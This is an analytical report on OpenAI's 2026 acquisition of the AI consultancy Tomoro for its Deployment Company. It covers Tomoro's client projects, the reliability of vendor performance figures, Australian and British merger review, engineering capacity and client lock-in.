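| Circles' CareX | 65% | Requests resolved without staff | OpenAI |

These figures also come from sellers, and the gap between 97% and 65% may reflect different definitions of success more than differences in quality. A supplier can count a conversation as successful when the customer stops writing, even if they gave up and phoned instead. But a resolution rate is at least meant to measure whether customers' problems were solved, while the 110 million figure mostly reflects how popular Supercell's games were before Tomoro arrived.

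*The Last Moat* gives a cost reduction of 90% for Supercell, which it calls "already proven", and a response time of seven seconds, down from about a day. The presentation dates from February 2026 or later, since it quotes a statement that Supercell's chief executive made that month. Its author is unknown, it doesn't explain how the figures were obtained, and Supercell has not confirmed them. It also argues for a much larger second project, so its author had a reason to make the first look successful.

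The seven-second figure is plausible because language models reply quickly at any hour, but it measures the wait for an answer, not for a solution. The 90% saving depends on what the author counted. Suppose a request costs £2 when an employee handles it and 20p when the agent does, which is 90% less. If the agent has to pass half of its requests to an employee, the average cost is £1.20 (20p for every request plus £2 for half of them), and Supercell saves only 40%. Tomoro's fee and the cost of maintaining the agent would reduce the saving further.

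Supercell may have automated some of its support before it hired Tomoro, in which case part of any saving over a fully human service would be due to the earlier system. A manager at Trailmix, a games studio majority-owned by Supercell, calls Supercell a customer of Helpshift, which sells support software with automation features.

Supercell has said little about the system. PocketGamer.biz's *Supercell's AI masterplan explained* reports that Otto Söderlund, who leads the company's AI work, listed player support among its current uses of AI. It does not report him naming a supplier or giving any results. His remark supports the claim that an AI player-support system exists, and OpenAI has named Supercell as a Tomoro client, but the unsigned presentation is the only source for the performance figures.

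Tomoro may also have built Supercell a tool for its own staff. *Experiments Platform*, an unsigned case study with Tomoro's branding, describes a system that lets employees publish small internal applications with a single command, without help from infrastructure specialists. It claims that the number of people able to do so rose from five to more than 500. Like the 110 million, this figure counts people who could use the system, and the case study does not report how many applications they published. Its fictional example is a product manager who builds a dashboard with Anthropic's model Claude, so Tomoro evidently helped clients use a competitor's product despite its alliance with OpenAI.

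### Eight to twelve weeks

Tomoro said it typically takes 8 to 12 weeks to get from a concept to a live system, and gave the support agent as an example. O'Neill said the airline launched the Concierge over 90 days, or just under 13 weeks. That is slightly longer than Tomoro's range but close enough to make the claim believable.

How the Concierge's timeline compares with Tomoro's target depends on whether O'Neill's 90 days include the roughly six weeks Tomoro spent on the trial version, which is unclear. If they don't, the project took about 19 weeks of work, plus whatever time the airline needed to decide whether to go ahead. A trial is surely part of getting from a concept to a live system, so in that case the Concierge would have missed the target by a wide margin.

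The end point is just as flexible, because a system is "live" once even a few customers can use it. Virgin Atlantic's "full rollout" suggests that it started with a smaller group, and O'Neill may have used that earlier launch as the end point.

Even 19 weeks would be quick for a large company. Microsoft says the assistant that Air India's own team developed was answering customers "within six months". The comparison is rough, because Air India was among the first airlines to attempt this and had earlier, weaker models than Tomoro did.

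"Typically" is the weakest part of the claim. Two fast projects show that Tomoro could sometimes meet its target or come close, but not how often it did. Tomoro has not published a list of its projects with their start and launch dates, or said how many clients stopped after the trial.

A short first phase is compatible with the much longer engagements, sometimes lasting years, that OpenAI describes for its own forward deployed engineers. The Concierge was still growing six months after its full release, so a client that budgets for 12 weeks can expect to pay for further work if the system succeeds. Somebody has to add features, update the answers, and retest the system whenever the underlying model changes.

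### Tesco, Fidelity International and other clients

In its launch announcement for the Deployment Company, OpenAI said Tomoro had worked on "mission-critical workflows" for companies such as Tesco, Virgin Atlantic and Supercell. A workflow is mission-critical if the business can't run properly without it. The term is too strong for Virgin Atlantic's travel assistant, which can't make bookings, because the airline could switch it off and still sell tickets through its website. OpenAI may have had other work for the airline in mind, but it gave no details.

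The announcement also did not describe Tomoro's work for Tesco, Britain's largest supermarket chain. Tomoro might have built something for shoppers, store staff or the supply chain.

*OpenAI Acquires Consulting Firm Tomoro* (2026), which credits The Next Web, states that Tomoro deployed custom AI systems for Tesco, the fund manager Fidelity International, the American toy company Mattel, the drinks company Red Bull and the National Basketball Association (NBA). The AI Track's *OpenAI Acquires Tomoro for a New $4 Billion AI Deployment Company* repeats three of the names. Neither article describes a project, and because both were published within days of the same announcement, their similar lists are weak confirmation of each other.

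Fidelity International has the longest public link to Tomoro of the five. In late 2025, ScotlandIS named Fidelity among the organisations for which Tomoro "already delivers" generative AI and autonomous agents. This is a little more specific than a logo on a website, but it doesn't show whether the agents worked with Fidelity's customers, its investment analysts or its back office. The difference matters because a tool that summarises research for an analyst carries much less risk than one that advises savers.

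Tomoro's project list doesn't name its pharmaceutical clients. The list includes AI tools that help drug companies speed up research, drug development and "breakthrough discovery". That description could fit a tool that searches scientific papers or one that proposes new molecules. A search tool could save researchers some hours each week within months of its launch. It would take years to judge a tool that proposes molecules, because the proposed drugs would first have to go through laboratory work and clinical trials.

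### Measuring the benefit

Public sources name eight Tomoro clients, including PremFina, its first. The sources describe what Tomoro built for only two of them, Virgin Atlantic and Supercell. Tomoro and OpenAI chose which projects to talk about, and they had an incentive to choose successful ones.

Such reports still show what is possible. The Concierge shows that a small airline with limited AI experience could, with help, give all its customers a talking assistant within months. O'Neill's account is especially credible where he describes what the assistant can't do, because those details make the assistant look less impressive. But hand-picked cases can't show what an average client got for its money.

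Usage figures would not show how many sales the Concierge causes either. Suppose that 100,000 people visit the airline's website and 10,000 of them use the Concierge. If 600 of those users (6%) and 2,550 of the other 90,000 visitors (2.8%) book a flight, users book at about twice the rate of non-users. The difference amounts to over 300 bookings, but the Concierge would not have caused all of them. People who take the time to discuss their travel plans are more likely to be serious about travelling, and many of them would have booked anyway.

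To find out how many, the airline could hide the Concierge from a randomly chosen group of another 100,000 visitors. If 3,000 of them book, compared with 3,150 in the group that could see it, the Concierge produced about 150 extra bookings, half of what the first comparison suggested. The airline has to compare everyone in the two groups, including those who ignored the Concierge, because only the complete groups are alike. It would also need more visitors to be confident, since a gap of 150 would turn up about one time in twenty even if the Concierge had no effect.

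Supercell could run a similar trial by sending a random share of support requests straight to employees. It could count how many players in each group wrote again about the same problem within a week. Reviewers could also check a sample of answers for mistakes without knowing whether a person or the agent wrote them. The cost comparison should include Tomoro's fees, model usage charges, and the time employees spend on cases the agent passes on.

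These trials would measure the whole system, including OpenAI's model and the work of the client's own engineers. Tomoro's contribution is harder to isolate, because a client might have achieved much the same with its own staff or another consultancy. The best available method would be to compare many similar projects that used the same models, some with Tomoro and some without, and it would have to include projects that clients abandoned.

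## The purchase agreement, regulatory review and completion

OpenAI announced on 11 May 2026 that it had agreed to buy Tomoro. Buyers and sellers often sign a contract first and transfer ownership later, at completion (also called closing), once they have met the contract's conditions. OpenAI expected to close "in the coming months", subject to customary conditions and any applicable regulatory approvals. Neither side has published the contract, so public information about it comes from press releases and the short notices that law firms post about their work.

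Some early reports treated the sale as finished. Axios wrote on launch day that DeployCo had already bought Tomoro. Cooley used "Acquires" in the headline of its notice, although the text refers to an "agreement to acquire". The closing conditions appear in the notice from Travers Smith, Tomoro's lawyers, and in *BBVA's Founding Partnership in the OpenAI Deployment Company* by Cleary Gottlieb, which advised BBVA.

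OpenAI promised about 150 engineers and specialists "from day one", but the sale would take months, and in the same announcement it describes what the team will do as part of DeployCo "after closing". "Day one" therefore can't mean 11 May if it refers to when Tomoro's staff joined DeployCo. It may mean the first day of ownership, or it may just be loose marketing language. Until completion, Tomoro was a separate business. DeployCo could have hired it as a subcontractor, much as the two sides had worked together before, but for engineers of its own it had to rely on those who came from OpenAI.

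### The buyer, the price and the staff

None of the notices gives the legal name of the company in the OpenAI group that bought Tomoro. The launch announcement describes OpenAI as the buyer and DeployCo as the business Tomoro's staff would join. In July, Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) counted Tomoro as DeployCo's own first acquisition. Both descriptions could be right, because OpenAI controls DeployCo and could have bought Tomoro through it, or bought the firm directly and then transferred it to DeployCo.

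MLex's *OpenAI-Ona deal sparks regulatory review in Australia* identifies OpenAI Group, which the OpenAI Foundation controls, as the buyer of the software company Ona in a later deal. OpenAI may also have bought Tomoro through OpenAI Group, but the comparison is weak because Ona was not part of DeployCo's launch.

Who paid for Tomoro depends partly on which OpenAI company bought it. If DeployCo used its own funds, the outside investors shared the cost. If another OpenAI company was the buyer, OpenAI may have paid alone, or it may have counted Tomoro toward its contribution to DeployCo.

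Neither OpenAI nor any of the law firms disclosed a price. The $4 billion mentioned in several headlines about the sale is the amount DeployCo raised.

The terms for keeping staff are also private. Most of a consultancy's value lies in its people, who can resign. Buyers of such firms often hold back part of the price, or pay it in shares, so that founders and senior engineers get the full amount only if they stay for several years. OpenAI has not said whether it did this. Travers Smith's team included employment and share option lawyers, but that doesn't show the deal had such terms, because a firm with employees and option schemes would want their advice in any sale. Employees can often cash in their options when a company changes hands, which leaves them with less reason to stay unless the new owner offers them something else.

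### Australia's review

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) is the only regulator known to have reviewed the purchase, although Tomoro had been in Australia for only about five months. According to MLex's *OpenAI's bid for Tomoro AI under review by Australian competition watchdog* (2026), the ACCC announced its review on 12 May and gave interested parties a week to comment. It noted Tomoro's focus on OpenAI's models.

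Australia introduced a stricter merger regime on 1 January 2026. Companies must notify the ACCC of deals above certain thresholds and wait for clearance before putting them into effect, according to Chambers' legal guide *Merger Control 2026* (2026). They can also apply for a waiver, but the ACCC publishes waiver applications only after deciding on them, according to its *About this register*. The ACCC was already consulting the public on 12 May, so OpenAI must have filed a full notification. The ACCC usually lists notifications within one business day of receiving them, so the filing was probably ready before OpenAI announced the deal.

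The first phase of a review lasts up to 30 business days unless the ACCC extends it, according to *Brewing at the ACCC* by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Counted from 12 May, that period ended in late June. Most reviews are quicker, and Chambers puts the average first-phase approval in early 2026 at 18 to 19 business days. At that pace, a decision on Tomoro would have come in the first ten days of June.

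The ACCC moves difficult cases to a second phase. Chambers lists six that had reached it by 30 June, and Tomoro is not among them. The ACCC therefore probably approved the purchase in June, though it could have extended the first phase. It publishes its decisions and reasons within one business day, so its register should show the exact date. Register entries also list the acquirer, usually with a company number, which would show which company bought Tomoro.

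The Australian filing is only weak evidence about the price. A company generally has to notify if the two businesses have combined Australian turnover of at least A$200 million and either the target accounts for at least A$50 million of it or the deal is worth at least A$250 million worldwide. A buyer with at least A$500 million of Australian turnover must also notify if the target has Australian turnover of at least A$10 million.

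Tomoro can't have had A$50 million of turnover in Australia, where it had only just opened, and even A$10 million seems unlikely. The price may therefore have been A$250 million or more, or about A$1.7 million for each of its 150 staff. But the filing doesn't prove that Tomoro cost that much, because companies may notify voluntarily and a buyer's earlier purchases of similar businesses can count toward the thresholds.

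### Merger control in Britain

Slaughter and May, a London law firm, advised OpenAI on UK competition law and foreign investment, and Travers Smith advised Tomoro on the same subjects. The law firms' notices don't show that anyone made a regulatory filing in the UK. Companies often get such advice to find out whether they need to file.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews mergers to protect competition. Unlike in Australia, companies don't have to notify the regulator or wait for its approval. The CMA can still investigate a deal that concerns it, according to A&O Shearman's *Merger control reforms*, and can order the buyer to keep the two businesses separate while it does so. It has jurisdiction only if the deal meets at least one of the tests below. The thresholds, which have applied since January 2025, come from Chambers and, for the hybrid test, from the legal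 blog Privacy World (2025).

| Test | Threshold | OpenAI and Tomoro |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | The target's UK turnover is above £100 million | Almost certainly not met |
| Share of supply | The parties together supply or buy at least 25% of some product or service in the UK, the deal increases that share, and at least one of them has UK turnover above £10 million | Met only if the CMA defines the service narrowly |
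| Hybrid | One party has a share of at least 33% and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a link to the UK | Possibly met |

To exceed £100 million in annual British revenue with 150 people, Tomoro would have needed to earn about £670,000 per employee, far more than consultancies normally do. Some of its staff also worked in Asia and Australia.

The share of supply test is harder to apply because the CMA has wide freedom to choose both the service and how to measure it. Tomoro's share of all AI consulting in Britain must be tiny, since firms such as Accenture and Capgemini do similar work with many more people. But the CMA can count workers instead of sales. When it reviewed the drug company Roche's purchase of the American gene-therapy firm Spark Therapeutics in 2019, it counted, among other things, the UK staff who worked on haemophilia treatments. If it counted the engineers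 in Britain who specialise in installing OpenAI's models, OpenAI and Tomoro together might well employ more than a quarter of them.

The government wants to limit this freedom. In January 2026 it proposed a closed list of criteria for calculating shares, and it confirmed the plan in May, according to The Global Legal Post. The change still needed legislation, so it did not protect OpenAI when the company signed the Tomoro deal.

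Parliament added the hybrid test to catch large companies that buy small ones, even where the two don't compete. Tomoro is British, which satisfies the requirement for a UK link, so whether the deal meets the test depends only on OpenAI's market share and UK turnover. ChatGPT's popularity makes it quite likely that OpenAI has a 33% share of some service in Britain, such as general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI doesn't publish its UK turnover, but £350 million is plausible for a company of its size.

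Jurisdiction would allow the CMA to investigate the purchase, but it could block the deal or attach conditions only if it found that the deal was likely to reduce competition substantially. That would be difficult to argue about a firm of 150 people with so many rivals.

The CMA does not appear to have opened a public case on Tomoro. It asked for comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI on 8 December 2023, before any formal investigation, and set up a case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). In March 2025 it decided that the partnership didn't qualify for a merger investigation. The absence of a similar page for Tomoro suggests that the CMA saw no need for a full inquiry. However, companies can send the CMA a short private briefing about a deal, and if it has no questions, the public may never hear of the briefing.

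The CMA normally has four months to act after a deal is completed and the main facts are public. If OpenAI completed the purchase between June and August, the four months would end between October and December 2026, or later if completion was not public at the time.

### The National Security and Investment Act

Britain reviews foreign investment under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which has no market-share or turnover threshold, so Tomoro's small size would not exempt the acquisition. The Act also applies to British buyers, although lawyers usually call this "foreign investment" review.

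A buyer must notify the government and wait for approval before it takes more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company that works in any of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. A deal completed without approval is legally void, and the buyer risks a fine of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI was buying all of Tomoro, so its duty to notify depended on whether Tomoro's work fell within one of those areas.

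An AI consultancy might seem certain to qualify, but the legal definition has two parts. The regulations made under the Act in 2021 first define AI as technology for programming or training a device or software to do all of the following in pursuit of a specific objective:

- perceive environments through the use of data
- interpret data using automated processing designed to approximate cognitive abilities
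- make recommendations, predictions or decisions

Tomoro's agents arguably fit this description. The Virgin Atlantic Concierge, for example, interprets a customer's request and recommends a flight.

The second part is much narrower. The company must research, develop or produce AI for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. The Concierge and Supercell's support agent don't clearly do any of these things. A shop camera system that recognises shoplifters would, and software that detects suspicious payments might, if "events" is read broadly. Tomoro's unexplained work for Tesco and Fidelity International could include such a project, and even one could bring the whole firm within the definition.

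On the public facts, OpenAI may not have had to notify the government. However, the government consulted in 2025 on changing the list of sensitive areas, so the wording in force in May 2026 may have been different. A cautious buyer might have notified anyway, since the Act allows voluntary notifications and a void purchase would be very damaging. The government can also call in deals outside the sensitive areas for review if it suspects a risk to national security.

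There is no public sign that the government reviewed the purchase. The government publishes orders that block deals or attach conditions to them, and no such order about Tomoro is publicly known. But it doesn't name the deals it clears, so it may have been notified of this one and cleared it without saying so publicly.

### The completion date

OpenAI does not appear to have announced that the purchase closed. The best evidence that it did is the notice in which Slaughter and May wrote that the acquisition "brought" about 150 engineers and specialists into DeployCo. Cooley used almost the same sentence in May but wrote "will bring", so the change of tense looks deliberate. The notice is undated but was online by August 2026.

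The wording could still be careless, as Cooley's headline was. If it is accurate, OpenAI completed the purchase between June, when the ACCC probably gave its approval, and August. Axios' 8 July report doesn't narrow this range, because it calls Tomoro an acquisition without mentioning whether the sale had closed.

Tomoro's filings at Companies House should give a firmer date. British companies have to report changes in who controls them, normally within weeks. The rules exclude many foreign companies, so this report may not name an American parent, but it would still show when the previous owners gave up control. The annual confirmation statement, which also reports changes in shareholders, is more likely to name the buyer. Companies House set the date of Tomoro's first statement at 12 October 2024. If Tomoro has kept to that date each year, its 2026 statement was due by 26 October.

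## What the Tomoro team added to the Deployment Company

Buying Tomoro gave OpenAI about 150 people who already deployed its models professionally. They brought their own clients and worked from Britain, Singapore and Australia.

The purchase let OpenAI decide which clients Tomoro's engineers work for, and the fees for their work now go to a business that OpenAI and its investors own. It did not increase the number of engineers who could install OpenAI's models, because Tomoro's staff were already doing that when the company was an OpenAI partner.

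### An experienced firm with many new staff

Engineers who have worked together can start a project faster than strangers can, because they have already agreed on how to write tests and who deals with the client, and they can reuse code from earlier jobs. Tomoro's teams also knew from experience some weaknesses of OpenAI's models, including the speech-to-speech model they had tried for Virgin Atlantic.

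Judging by Tomoro's headcounts, close to a third of the staff had joined in the five months before the announcement, or more if others had left in that time. These recruits may have had long careers elsewhere, but few can have seen many Tomoro projects from start to finish.

Some of the 150 "deployment specialists" from Tomoro probably don't write code for clients. A consultancy also needs managers, designers, recruiters and salespeople, and OpenAI may have included some of them in that count.

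Tomoro's contracts would normally continue under the new owner, although some contracts let a client leave if the supplier is sold. DeployCo could therefore expect paying work from the start, but that work left Tomoro's engineers less time for new projects. In late July, 赵 reported that DeployCo was still choosing its first clients and would favour companies that had long worked with OpenAI. Tomoro's earlier projects probably took up most of its staff's time that summer.

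The overseas offices may have been harder to replace than the British ones. *The hottest new AI job* (Lee, 2026) reported a surge in vacancies for forward deployed engineers in Singapore, where Tomoro already had a team. A local office matters because the engineers spend much of their time with clients. In Ojstersek's *Inside OpenAI's Forward Deployed Engineer Role* (2026), OpenAI's Colin Jarvis says new recruits to the in-house team should expect to spend about half their time on customers' premises. In Japan the share is about 80%.

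OpenAI was also building its own team in Britain. In *Manager, Forward Deployed Engineering*, it advertised for a "foundational" manager to expand its group of FDEs in London. The wording suggests that the group was still small at the time, so Tomoro's British staff would have made a large difference there too.

### Buying, hiring and using partners

At the rate its in-house team grew, OpenAI would have needed between eight and 21 months to recruit 150 people one at a time. According to Ojstersek, that team started with two people in 2025 and had about 140 by mid-August 2026, so it added between seven and 18 people a month, depending on when in 2025 it started. If the purchase closed by August, Tomoro's staff arrived within four months of the announcement, although the two sides must have started negotiating well before it.

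Competition for such engineers was growing as well. Rijo (2026), in *Forward-deployed engineer*, cites data from the jobs site Indeed showing that postings for the role rose by more than 800% in nine months of 2025. A new job title can grow that fast from a small base, and some employers may only have renamed existing jobs. But the largest technology companies were recruiting too. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced a $1 billion organisation that is meant to place thousands of engineers with customers, according to TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*

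*One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) puts engineers' pay at more than $188,000 a year, which comes to about $28 million for 150 engineers. Many of Tomoro's staff probably earned less, since the top salary the company advertised in Edinburgh in 2024 was £135,000.

OpenAI paid the purchase price on top of the salaries it would have owed if it had hired the engineers directly. If the price was A$250 million, as Australia's merger thresholds weakly suggest, OpenAI paid about six times Fore's annual figure for each person. It would recover part of this through fees from Tomoro's clients, which newly hired engineers don't bring. Even so, buying Tomoro was very likely the most expensive way to get these engineers, and OpenAI paid the extra mostly to save time.

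OpenAI also took a third route, working with consultancies. It is putting $150 million into a partner network that includes Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Bain and Accenture, according to 赵. These firms employ far more people than DeployCo could hope to hire through acquisitions, and the client pays for them. Vikas Taneja, who manages BCG's partnerships, said their main strength is helping companies with wider problems such as change management, which means getting managers and staff to work differently. However, OpenAI can't order a consultancy to serve a particular client first or stop it from recommending another developer's model.

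| | Buying Tomoro | Hiring 150 people | Using consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Within four months of the announcement, if the sale closed by August | About 8 to 21 months at the in-house team's pace | Quick, if the consultancy has trained staff available |
| Cost to OpenAI | Undisclosed price plus salaries, less fees from existing clients | Recruitment and salaries | Support for the partners; clients pay the fees |
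| Control over the work | Full after completion | Full | Limited to what the partner agrees to |
| Risk that staff leave | Whole teams may follow a founder | People mostly leave one by one | The consultancy replaces leavers but may move people to other work |

OpenAI could lose the people it gained by buying Tomoro, especially while so many employers want FDEs. Ed Broussard left Accenture about three years after it bought his previous consultancy, and other former Accenture staff joined him at Tomoro. If 20% of Tomoro's people left in a year, DeployCo would lose 30 people, or six teams of five.

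### OpenAI's in-house engineers

OpenAI's in-house FDEs do much the same work as DeployCo's, but their main purpose is different. Jarvis told Ojstersek that OpenAI wants to keep the in-house team relatively small and focused on learning what customers need, while DeployCo keeps growing to meet demand. The in-house team works with OpenAI's sales organisation and its product and research teams, and passes information between them.

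In one project in Japan, the customer wants to replace many old applications, and migrating a single one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An FDE might spend a day with the payments team learning what the new system has to get right, the next day writing tests based on those conversations, and another day writing migration code. During the project, the engineers noticed that one model kept making simple mistakes. When this happens, they try to tell the researchers exactly which kind of task causes trouble, such as translating COBOL (an old language still common in banking) into Java, and ask for more training data on it.

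OpenAI also tries to reuse what its engineers build. According to OpenAI's *Platform Engineer, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)*, platform engineers join the customer project teams they can help most, make the teams' code more robust and turn parts of it into reusable components. OpenAI's *Forward deployed engineers bringing AI to enterprises* calls this cycle "build, prove, generalize" and says it has contributed to products such as a toolkit for building agents.

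Tomoro's engineers could use these components and add to them. They had worked on mobile games and an airline's website, so they had probably run into problems that the in-house team hadn't. Tomoro could have reported such problems to OpenAI as an outside partner, but it had less reason then to share code that gave it an advantage over other consultancies.

The in-house engineers on loan to DeployCo could show Tomoro's staff how OpenAI works and whom to ask about a fault in a model. But lending them shrinks the in-house team. If 20 of its 140 people moved, the team would lose a seventh of its staff just as it was supposed to be learning from more customers.

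Jarvis dates the start of OpenAI's in-house FDE team to 2025. 赵 writes that Arnaud Fournier, now at DeployCo, had led OpenAI's FDEs for four years, but that may be his total time at OpenAI.

### From diagnostic to daily use

In its launch announcement, OpenAI said a typical engagement starts with a diagnostic to find where AI would be most valuable. The client and the engineers then choose a few workflows, and the engineers design, build, test and install a system for each. OpenAI expected Tomoro's team to speed up the work between choosing a workflow and putting the system into daily use.

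Suppose the client is a plumbing wholesaler whose customers email their orders. During the diagnostic, Tomoro's staff would sit with the wholesaler's employees and measure how they spend their time. They might find that the sales desk spends 200 hours a day typing in 2,000 orders, at six minutes each, while the legal department spends 20 hours a week summarising contracts. That would make order entry the better target.

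A diagnostic that produces a long list of ideas but no measurements has failed, because nobody will be able to tell later whether the system saved any time. DeployCo also has a conflict of interest at this stage, because it earns more if it finds something to build. The wholesaler should be a little suspicious if DeployCo concludes that every department needs an AI agent.

The wholesaler's managers and the engineers then choose the workflows together. Tomoro's staff would check that the company has kept enough old orders to test a system on, and that the head of the sales desk wants one. A reluctant sales desk may not cause trouble until weeks later, when it can't spare anybody to answer the engineers' questions. Another warning sign is a list of ten priority workflows, since a team of five can't build ten systems at once.

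In the design stage, the team decides which parts of the job to give to the model. A customer may write "ten of the usual elbows, please". The model can work out that these are pipe fittings, but ordinary software should look up the customer's past orders and the current price, because software is cheaper and more predictable than the model. If the order is still ambiguous, a salesperson should confirm it. The usual sign of a weak design is exceptions that keep turning up, such as discounts that one salesperson agreed years ago and never wrote down.

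Building the system mostly means connecting the model to the wholesaler's software with the right permissions. Projects can easily get stuck here, because a system that can enter real orders needs the approval of the wholesaler's security team, while a demonstration with made-up orders doesn't. If the engineers are still using made-up orders after several weeks, the project is probably in trouble, however good the demonstration looks.

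OpenAI's work with the tractor maker John Deere is a good example of how to test AI tools. OpenAI's engineers built AI recommendations for farmers in the planting season, reviewed hundreds of real examples with experts, and created their own tests to measure accuracy. OpenAI reports that farmers reduced their use of chemicals by up to 70%. That figure is the best result, and the average may have been much lower.

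Tomoro's staff could test the wholesaler's system on 500 old orders, comparing its entries with the correct ones. If it gets 441 of 450 typed emails right but only 35 of 50 scanned forms, its overall score is 95%, even though it gets three in ten scans wrong. The engineers could send all scanned forms to a salesperson until they fix the problem.

OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer*, a job advertisement for London, says engineers will measure their success partly by whether customers adopt the system and whether it has a measurable effect on the customers' work. The wholesaler's salespeople, for example, might use the new system for every order but check each entry against the original email because they don't trust it. If checking takes four minutes, the system saves only two of the six minutes they used to spend on each order.

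The engineers also have to leave eventually. Jarvis thinks forward-deployed engineers should make themselves unnecessary, and that a client who needs them again for the same problem usually didn't get a complete solution the first time. This is a good standard for the wholesaler, but it is slightly awkward for DeployCo because it earns more when clients keep coming back. In its Enterprise Frontier Program, OpenAI pairs DeployCo's engineers with a client's own AI team, which is supposed to take over their methods and extend them. This only helps clients that have suitable engineers, and many mid-sized companies have none.

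### How many jobs 150 people can do

Tomoro's team of 150 could finish 120 client jobs a year if 80% of them were on client work at any time, in teams of five, and each job took ten weeks, the middle of the 8-to-12-week range that Tomoro advertised. The other 20% would be managing, recruiting, training or waiting for their next project. These assumptions give 24 teams, each finishing five jobs in a year of 50 working weeks. At that rate, one job for each of the 2,000 businesses that DeployCo's partners sponsor would take nearly 17 years.

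The table shows how the result changes with smaller teams and longer jobs.

| Team size | 10-week jobs | 25-week jobs | 50-week jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 people | 300 a year; 7 years for 2,000 | 120 a year; 17 years | 60 a year; 33 years |
| 3 people | 200 a year; 10 years | 80 a year; 25 years | 40 a year; 50 years |
| 5 people | 120 a year; 17 years | 48 a year; 42 years | 24 a year; 83 years |

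Smaller teams help only if they don't take proportionally longer. Two people who need 25 weeks use as much labour as five people who need ten, so DeployCo gains nothing by splitting a team that way. The longer jobs in the table are realistic, since Jarvis has said some engagements last for years.

Several of these assumptions are optimistic. A team can rarely start a new job the day after finishing the last one, and finished systems need maintenance. If each system takes one engineer one day a week, 120 systems would occupy 24 engineers, a fifth of those on client work. DeployCo would have to hand maintenance over to clients or keep hiring to maintain its capacity for new projects.

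However, the task is smaller than serving all 2,000 businesses, because some will prefer a consultancy or a ready-made product and others will do the work themselves. If only one in five wanted an engagement, Tomoro's 24 teams could serve them all in a little over three years. Later engagements may also go faster. A system that reads orders for one wholesaler could be mostly ready for the next, although the second company's price list and habits would still take time to learn.

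Even with these allowances, the purchase looks like only a start. DeployCo would need about 830 people to do one ten-week job for each of the 2,000 businesses within three years. Covering the investors' guaranteed 17.5% simple return from fees alone would require each of the 120 jobs to earn about $5.8 million above its costs. Few companies would pay that for ten weeks' work by five people.

### Northslope and DeployCo's growth

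OpenAI then moved to add more engineers through another acquisition. On 8 July 2026, less than two months after the launch, Axios reported that DeployCo had agreed to acquire Northslope. OpenAI did not disclose the terms, and the deal still needed regulatory approval.

Axios wrote that the Northslope deal would expand DeployCo's staff to hundreds of FDEs, but Dina, citing Axios, wrote that Northslope alone adds hundreds. Axios is the better source because OpenAI gave it the story. Its version also fits better with Ojstersek's later figure of about 200 people at DeployCo in mid-August.

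If that figure already included Northslope, Tomoro's 150 left only about 50 others, including engineers on loan from OpenAI and anyone DeployCo had hired itself. If the Northslope deal was still waiting for approval, the firm could be larger. "Hundreds" might also have included OpenAI's in-house team, which together with DeployCo's 200 would make about 340. Tomoro's staff were probably still the majority at DeployCo that summer, if their own deal had closed. Under the same assumptions, 200 people could finish 160 ten-week jobs a year and would need 12.5 years to serve the 2,000 businesses.

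Tomoro's best-known systems are for conversations with an airline's passengers and a game developer's players, while Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir, builds AI applications on Palantir's software. In a 2025 Business Wire press release, Northslope listed healthcare, energy, manufacturing, financial services and national security among the industries it shared with Palantir. Northslope would give DeployCo more people who knew how to work with the internal data of factories and hospitals.

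The match is not perfect, because Northslope's engineers specialise in a method tied to Palantir's platform. Bill Ward, Northslope's founder and chief executive, said in the same release that "ontology-first AI is the only option" for companies that want to lead their industries. An ontology, in Palantir's sense, is a map of things such as a company's orders, machines and staff, linked to the data about them and to the actions that software may take. The engineers can still connect OpenAI's models to Palantir's platform, but some of their habits and much of their old code may be of little use to a client without Palantir's software.

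OpenAI (2026) announced on 13 August that its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, who had spoken for DeployCo at its launch, would leave after a transition period. Dali Rajic, previously president of the security company Wiz, would replace her. Dresser worked for OpenAI and not for DeployCo, so her departure doesn't show that anything had gone wrong at DeployCo. But a few weeks earlier DeployCo was still looking for its first clients, and the executive responsible for OpenAI's relationships with large customers could influence which clients DeployCo got.

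There is little public evidence of what Tomoro's team has achieved since joining. The two case studies that OpenAI uses to advertise DeployCo, BBVA and John Deere, describe OpenAI's own work with them. The BBVA project began with an early installation of ChatGPT Enterprise and is now expanding to 120,000 employees in 25 countries. OpenAI also mentions work on drug approvals, a bank's back office and call centres, but does not name Tomoro.

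By early December 2026, OpenAI did not appear to have published how many projects DeployCo had finished or how many of Tomoro's 150 people remained. It also had not announced what role Broussard would have.

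## What the purchase means for clients, consultancies and rival AI companies

Tomoro already had close commercial ties to OpenAI before the sale, but now OpenAI owns it. This gives Tomoro a reason to recommend OpenAI's models to clients even when a rival's would be cheaper or better for the job.

The change may be small for many of those clients, because Tomoro already focused on OpenAI's models. But as an independent firm, it could also use other developers' models. In its launch announcement for DeployCo, OpenAI describes connecting only "OpenAI models" to customers' systems.

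Clients of Fractional AI, an American consultancy, may have been more surprised. *Anthropic's Ode buys the consultancy Casper Studios* (Dina, 2026) reports that Fractional had been an OpenAI partner for eleven months when Anthropic's services venture bought it in May 2026, and that it ended the partnership when the deal closed. Companies that had hired Fractional for its knowledge of OpenAI's models now had an adviser tied to OpenAI's main rival.

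None of Tomoro's named clients appears to have said publicly whether Tomoro continued working for it after the purchase. Tomoro evidently expected to keep them, since it promised on LinkedIn to "amplify the change we're already creating for our customers" (quoted by Greenberg). Virgin Atlantic was planning to extend its Concierge in June, but it may have been using its own engineers by then.

### How a client comes to depend on one supplier

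Constellation Research expects senior executives to judge DeployCo by the risk of lock-in, where a customer can't leave a supplier without great expense. With AI systems, lock-in builds up gradually during ordinary engineering work, as it could for the plumbing wholesaler that wants a model to read its emailed orders.

The engineers start by writing prompts, the standing instructions for how the model should handle an order. Whenever the model makes a mistake, such as confusing ten boxes of fittings with ten fittings, they add a sentence to prevent it. After a few months the prompts are full of corrections for one model's mistakes. Another model may not need those corrections, and will make different mistakes.

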